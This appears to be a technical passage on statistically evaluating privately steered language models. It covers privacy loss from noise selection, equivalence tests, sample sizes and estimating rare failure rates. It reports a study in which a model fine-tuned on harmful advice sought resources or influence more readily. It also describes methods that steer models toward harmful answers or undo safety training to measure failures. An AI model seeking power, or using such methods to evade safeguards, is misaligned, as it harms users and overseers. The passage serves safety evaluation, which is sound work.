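If the vector fails its test, drawing new noise and trying again can weaken the patients' privacy, even if the hospital releases only the best vector, because each draw is another computation on their records. Suppose one patient's record raises the chance of a bad draw from 20% to just under 30%, which ε = 0.4 allows. If the hospital makes ten draws and releases the best, it releases a bad vector only when all ten are bad. That is about 55 times as likely with the record as without it, which corresponds to ε = 4.

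Private selection, the subject of *Private Selection from Private Candidates* (2018), causes much less privacy loss because the number of draws is random. *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning* (2024) describes an algorithm that picks a number k at random, runs the private method k times, scores each result and releases only the best. If each run satisfies ε-DP with δ = 0 and k follows a geometric distribution, the whole procedure satisfies 3ε-DP, however large k turns out to be.

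A simple variant shows why the privacy loss stops growing. Suppose the hospital draws until a vector passes a public test and keeps the number of draws secret. The chance of releasing a given passing vector is the chance of drawing it divided by the chance that a draw passes. One record can change each of these two chances by a factor of at most e^ε, so it can change their ratio by a factor of at most e^(2ε). With Gaussian noise, δ also grows, roughly in inverse proportion to the chance that a draw passes.

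*Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy* (2021) finds that ε may double or triple in realistic settings. When the increase is prohibitive, it suggests stating the privacy guarantee both with and without the hyperparameter selection step.

Redrawing the noise probably wouldn't help the hospital much anyway. The length of the sideways noise barely varies between draws, so if one vector has too much for the model to work properly, the next probably will too. The hospital should first try changes that need only the noisy vector, such as a different multiplier λ. It should then run the final test on new questions, because settings chosen for their results on the first set will look better on that set than they really are.

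### One vector or the whole method

A claim about a method, such as "PSA retains 90% of the effect", covers every noise draw the method might produce, whereas the hospital only needs to know how the vector it releases performs. If accuracy varies between draws with a standard deviation of 2 points, testing one draw, even on unlimited questions, would leave the method's average uncertain by about 4 points in either direction. Testing 20 draws would reduce that to about 0.9 points. To show with 95% confidence that at least 95% of draws pass a test, a researcher needs to test 59 draws without a failure. Researchers can run these tests on public datasets, where privacy loss doesn't matter.

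A single random draw can change the outcome of a test, as research on compressing models shows. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) compared two ways of storing a model's weights in 4 bits that both rely on a random sample of text. Across five samples, changing the sample reversed which method scored higher in 5 of 8 combinations of model and benchmark.

### Why "no significant difference" isn't enough

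A non-significant difference may mean that the noise does no harm, or that the test was too small to detect the harm. An equivalence test separates these cases. Before testing, the developer declares a margin m, the largest difference they consider negligible. They then compute a 90% confidence interval for the difference between the private and non-private scores, and conclude that the two are equivalent only if the whole interval lies between −m and m. This amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level. A small test gives a wide interval, so it usually can't establish equivalence.

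Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, applied such a test to steering under weight compression, not privacy noise. They steered the sentiment of three models and measured how much this lowered their accuracy on math problems, with and without compressed weights. Their equivalence margin was 3 points. With 8-bit weights, the drop in accuracy differed by −1.0 points (interval −2.6 to 0.7), so they labeled the result equivalent. With 4-bit weights, it differed by −1.7 points (interval −6.7 to 3.3), so they labeled the result inconclusive. An ordinary significance test would not have distinguished the two results, because neither difference is statistically significant.

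Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and none had declared a margin in advance.

The margin should depend on the size of the effect. If ordinary steering gains 6 points, a margin of 2 points would allow the noise to remove a third of the gain. Showing that at least 80% of the gain remains requires a margin of 1.2 points.

Testing several behaviors makes it harder to confirm that a private intervention still works. Suppose a private vector has no true loss on any of seven behaviors, and each equivalence test has an 80% chance of confirming that. If the tests are independent, the vector passes all seven only 21% of the time. Raising that to 80% requires each test to have a power of about 97%.

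### How many questions a test needs

Suppose the non-private model is right 70% of the time and the hospital wants to detect a 2-point change. If each model answers its own set of independent questions, the number needed per model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · 2 · 0.7 · 0.3 / 0.02² ≈ 8,200

Here 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a true change of 2 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the general formula.

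Steering tests are much smaller. Braun and colleagues used 500 test questions per behavior, and Bhandari and Wade measured math accuracy on 200 problems at a time. The seven datasets used to test PSA contain 290 to 1,000 examples each.

Giving both models the same questions helps a lot. Questions that both get right or both get wrong cancel out, so only disagreements add noise. The formula then uses the share of questions on which the models disagree in place of 2 · 0.7 · 0.3, or 0.42. If they disagree on 10%, detecting a 2-point change takes about 2,000 questions. The table shows the smallest change that a test would detect 80% of the time:

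| Questions | Different questions for each model | Same questions, 10% disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 26 points | 13 points |
| 200 | 13 points | 6.3 points |
| 500 | 8.1 points | 4.0 points |
| 1,000 | 5.7 points | 2.8 points |
| 8,200 | 2.0 points | 1.0 point |

In Singh's collection of 1,707 comparisons between compressed and original models, the median disagreement was 12%. Singh calculates that, at that rate, an equivalence test with a 2-point margin and 80% power needs 1,855 questions if both models answer the same ones, or 7,722 per model if they answer different ones. Both figures are too low. With 1,855 shared questions, two models with no true difference would pass both one-sided tests only about 60% of the time. Reaching 80% takes about 2,570 questions. But 1,855 is enough for 80% power if the hospital only wants to rule out that the private model is more than 2 points worse.

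The disagreements also matter in themselves. In 145 of Singh's comparisons, the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. Privacy noise could also change many individual answers without changing the average.

The sample size in these calculations is the number of independent questions. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) wrote 30 questions about self-interest, each in six phrasings, and counted them as 30 rather than 180. The test could detect shifts of about 3 to 11 points, depending on the model.

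If new questions are hard to find, collecting several answers to each existing question also helps. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. On multiple-choice tests, a researcher can use the model's probability for each option instead of sampling answers, which removes the randomness of sampling. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that this randomness usually adds more noise than the choice of questions does.

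Tests of free text usually use another model as the judge. Kaplan points out that if the judge makes the same errors on the private and non-private models, those errors largely cancel in the comparison. They still matter when the hospital wants an absolute failure rate. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses a small set of human labels to correct for the judge's errors before testing whether that rate is below a limit.

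The test should also use the settings the chatbot will run with. Kaplan fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical advice, three quarters of it harmful, and compared it with a version trained only on correct advice. When the models reasoned before answering, the one trained on harmful advice passed up chances to gain resources or influence 1.2 points less often than the comparison version, a difference that could be due to chance. With reasoning switched off, the gap was 30 points. A hospital that tested with reasoning on and later turned it off to save money could miss most of the damage.

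### Variation between prompts

Average accuracy doesn't show what share of prompts a vector pushes the wrong way, and that share can be large even without privacy noise. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* found in 2024 that steering moved almost half of the inputs the wrong way in many datasets. Braun found that this share was 9.5% to 22.5% in the six datasets where steering worked best and about half in the six where it worked worst.

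In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), about a quarter of prompts resisted steering at standard strengths. A steering multiplier of 8 almost always had an effect, but often made the answers incoherent or off-topic.

Fan, Cheng and colleagues ran the largest of these tests in *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026). They generated 1.4 million steered answers from three small models, using 150 concepts, 50 prompts and many steering strengths. A steered answer counted as a success if it showed the concept and still responded coherently to the prompt. Between 11% and 23% of answers succeeded, depending on the model and the method, but these figures seem to include strengths that were far too weak or too strong. The range of strengths that worked varied greatly between concepts and less between prompts.

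Clipping and noise can change the best strength λ, so testing the private and non-private vectors at the same λ may put one at a disadvantage. It is fairer to tune λ separately for each vector, or to choose values of λ that give both vectors the same effect on the target behavior and then compare their side effects, as Bhandari and Wade do.

Privacy noise is most likely to reverse the original vector's effect on prompts where that effect was close to zero. Since the noise raises the effect on some of these prompts and lowers it on others, the average may stay the same. The hospital should therefore compare the private and non-private vectors prompt by prompt. It can do this on public questions, using a non-private vector made from synthetic data, or the one made from patient data if only the hospital ever sees the results.

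The noisy vector alone can also give the hospital an early warning that steering may be unreliable. Braun and colleagues found that steering is more reliable when the difference vectors from individual examples point in similar directions. The squared length of their true mean, m², reflects this agreement. The hospital can estimate m² by subtracting the expected squared length of the noise from the squared length of the noisy vector. When m² is 0.25, the estimate is typically off by about 0.04.

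Results from one model may not carry over to another. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three other steering methods on up to 36 models and found no improvement in many of the models.

### Rare failures

Suppose the chatbot suggests no dangerous dose in 1,000 independent test conversations. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)^1000, which falls to about 5% at p = 0.3%. The test therefore rules out rates above about 0.3% with 95% confidence. For n conversations without a failure, the limit is about 3/n, the "rule of three". *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-sided version of this calculation, which gives 0.37%.

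Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 conversations without a failure. If noise had raised the rate from 1 to 50 in 100,000, a test of 1,000 conversations would still have a 61% chance of finding no failures.

Asking each question once is especially misleading. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. The model's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when they sampled 10,000 random answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

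Angell and colleagues also reduce the number of samples needed. They steer the model toward harmful answers and sample from the steered model. To correct for the steering, they weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the steered one. They could estimate harmful-answer rates of around 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples, and the method generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting.

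*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) estimates how often a model fails when failures are rare. The method reverses the change that safety training made to the model's next-token probabilities, and continues past the original model until failures are common enough to count. It then uses the probabilities of the failed answers to estimate how quickly the failure rate changes along this path, and extrapolates back to the original and safety-trained models. In 37 of 41 tests, the estimate was within a factor of three of the rate from direct counting. About 1,000 labeled answers were enough to estimate rates near 1 in 100,000.

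The hospital could try this because it has both an untouched and a privately steered chatbot. An estimate accurate to within a factor of three would be enough to detect a rise from 1 to 50 in 100,000, but not a doubling. ALE also works best for failures that the training made rarer. If the privacy noise created a new kind of failure, reversing the change might not make it more common. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by sampling only from the model under test and devoting more of the samples to partial answers that seem to be heading toward a failure.

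These methods still depend on which prompts the hospital tests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates the chance of a bad answer for each prompt, fits a curve to the ten riskiest prompts and extrapolates to a larger number of prompts. When 900 prompts were used to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten 86% of the time. The forecasts assume that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts.

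None of these experiments used models with privacy noise, so the hospital should check any estimate against a direct count of a failure that happens often enough to count.

### What to report

A report on a private intervention should include:

- **Scores:** results on each behavior for the untouched model, the non-private version, a version with clipping but no noise, and the private version, all on the same questions and with confidence intervals. An overall average isn't enough. In Kaplan's preliminary tests, the average over seven behaviors didn't move even though individual behaviors did.
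- **Equivalence:** the margin, declared before the test, the number of independent questions, and how many answers changed in each direction. Singh also recommends publishing the individual answers, which costs no privacy if the questions are public.
- **Noise draws:** how many the researchers tested and how much the results varied. For a single release, the report should state whether the developer redrew the noise after seeing a test result.
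- **Privacy:** the total ε and δ over all layers and training steps, including any tuning or selection on private data. The report should also state whether the guarantee covers a judgment, a whole record or everything from one person, and who adds the noise.
- **Tails:** the share of prompts that moved the wrong way, and the number of trials and failures for each rare behavior. If the hospital found no dangerous doses in 30,000 independent conversations, it could report with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 for conversations like those in the test.
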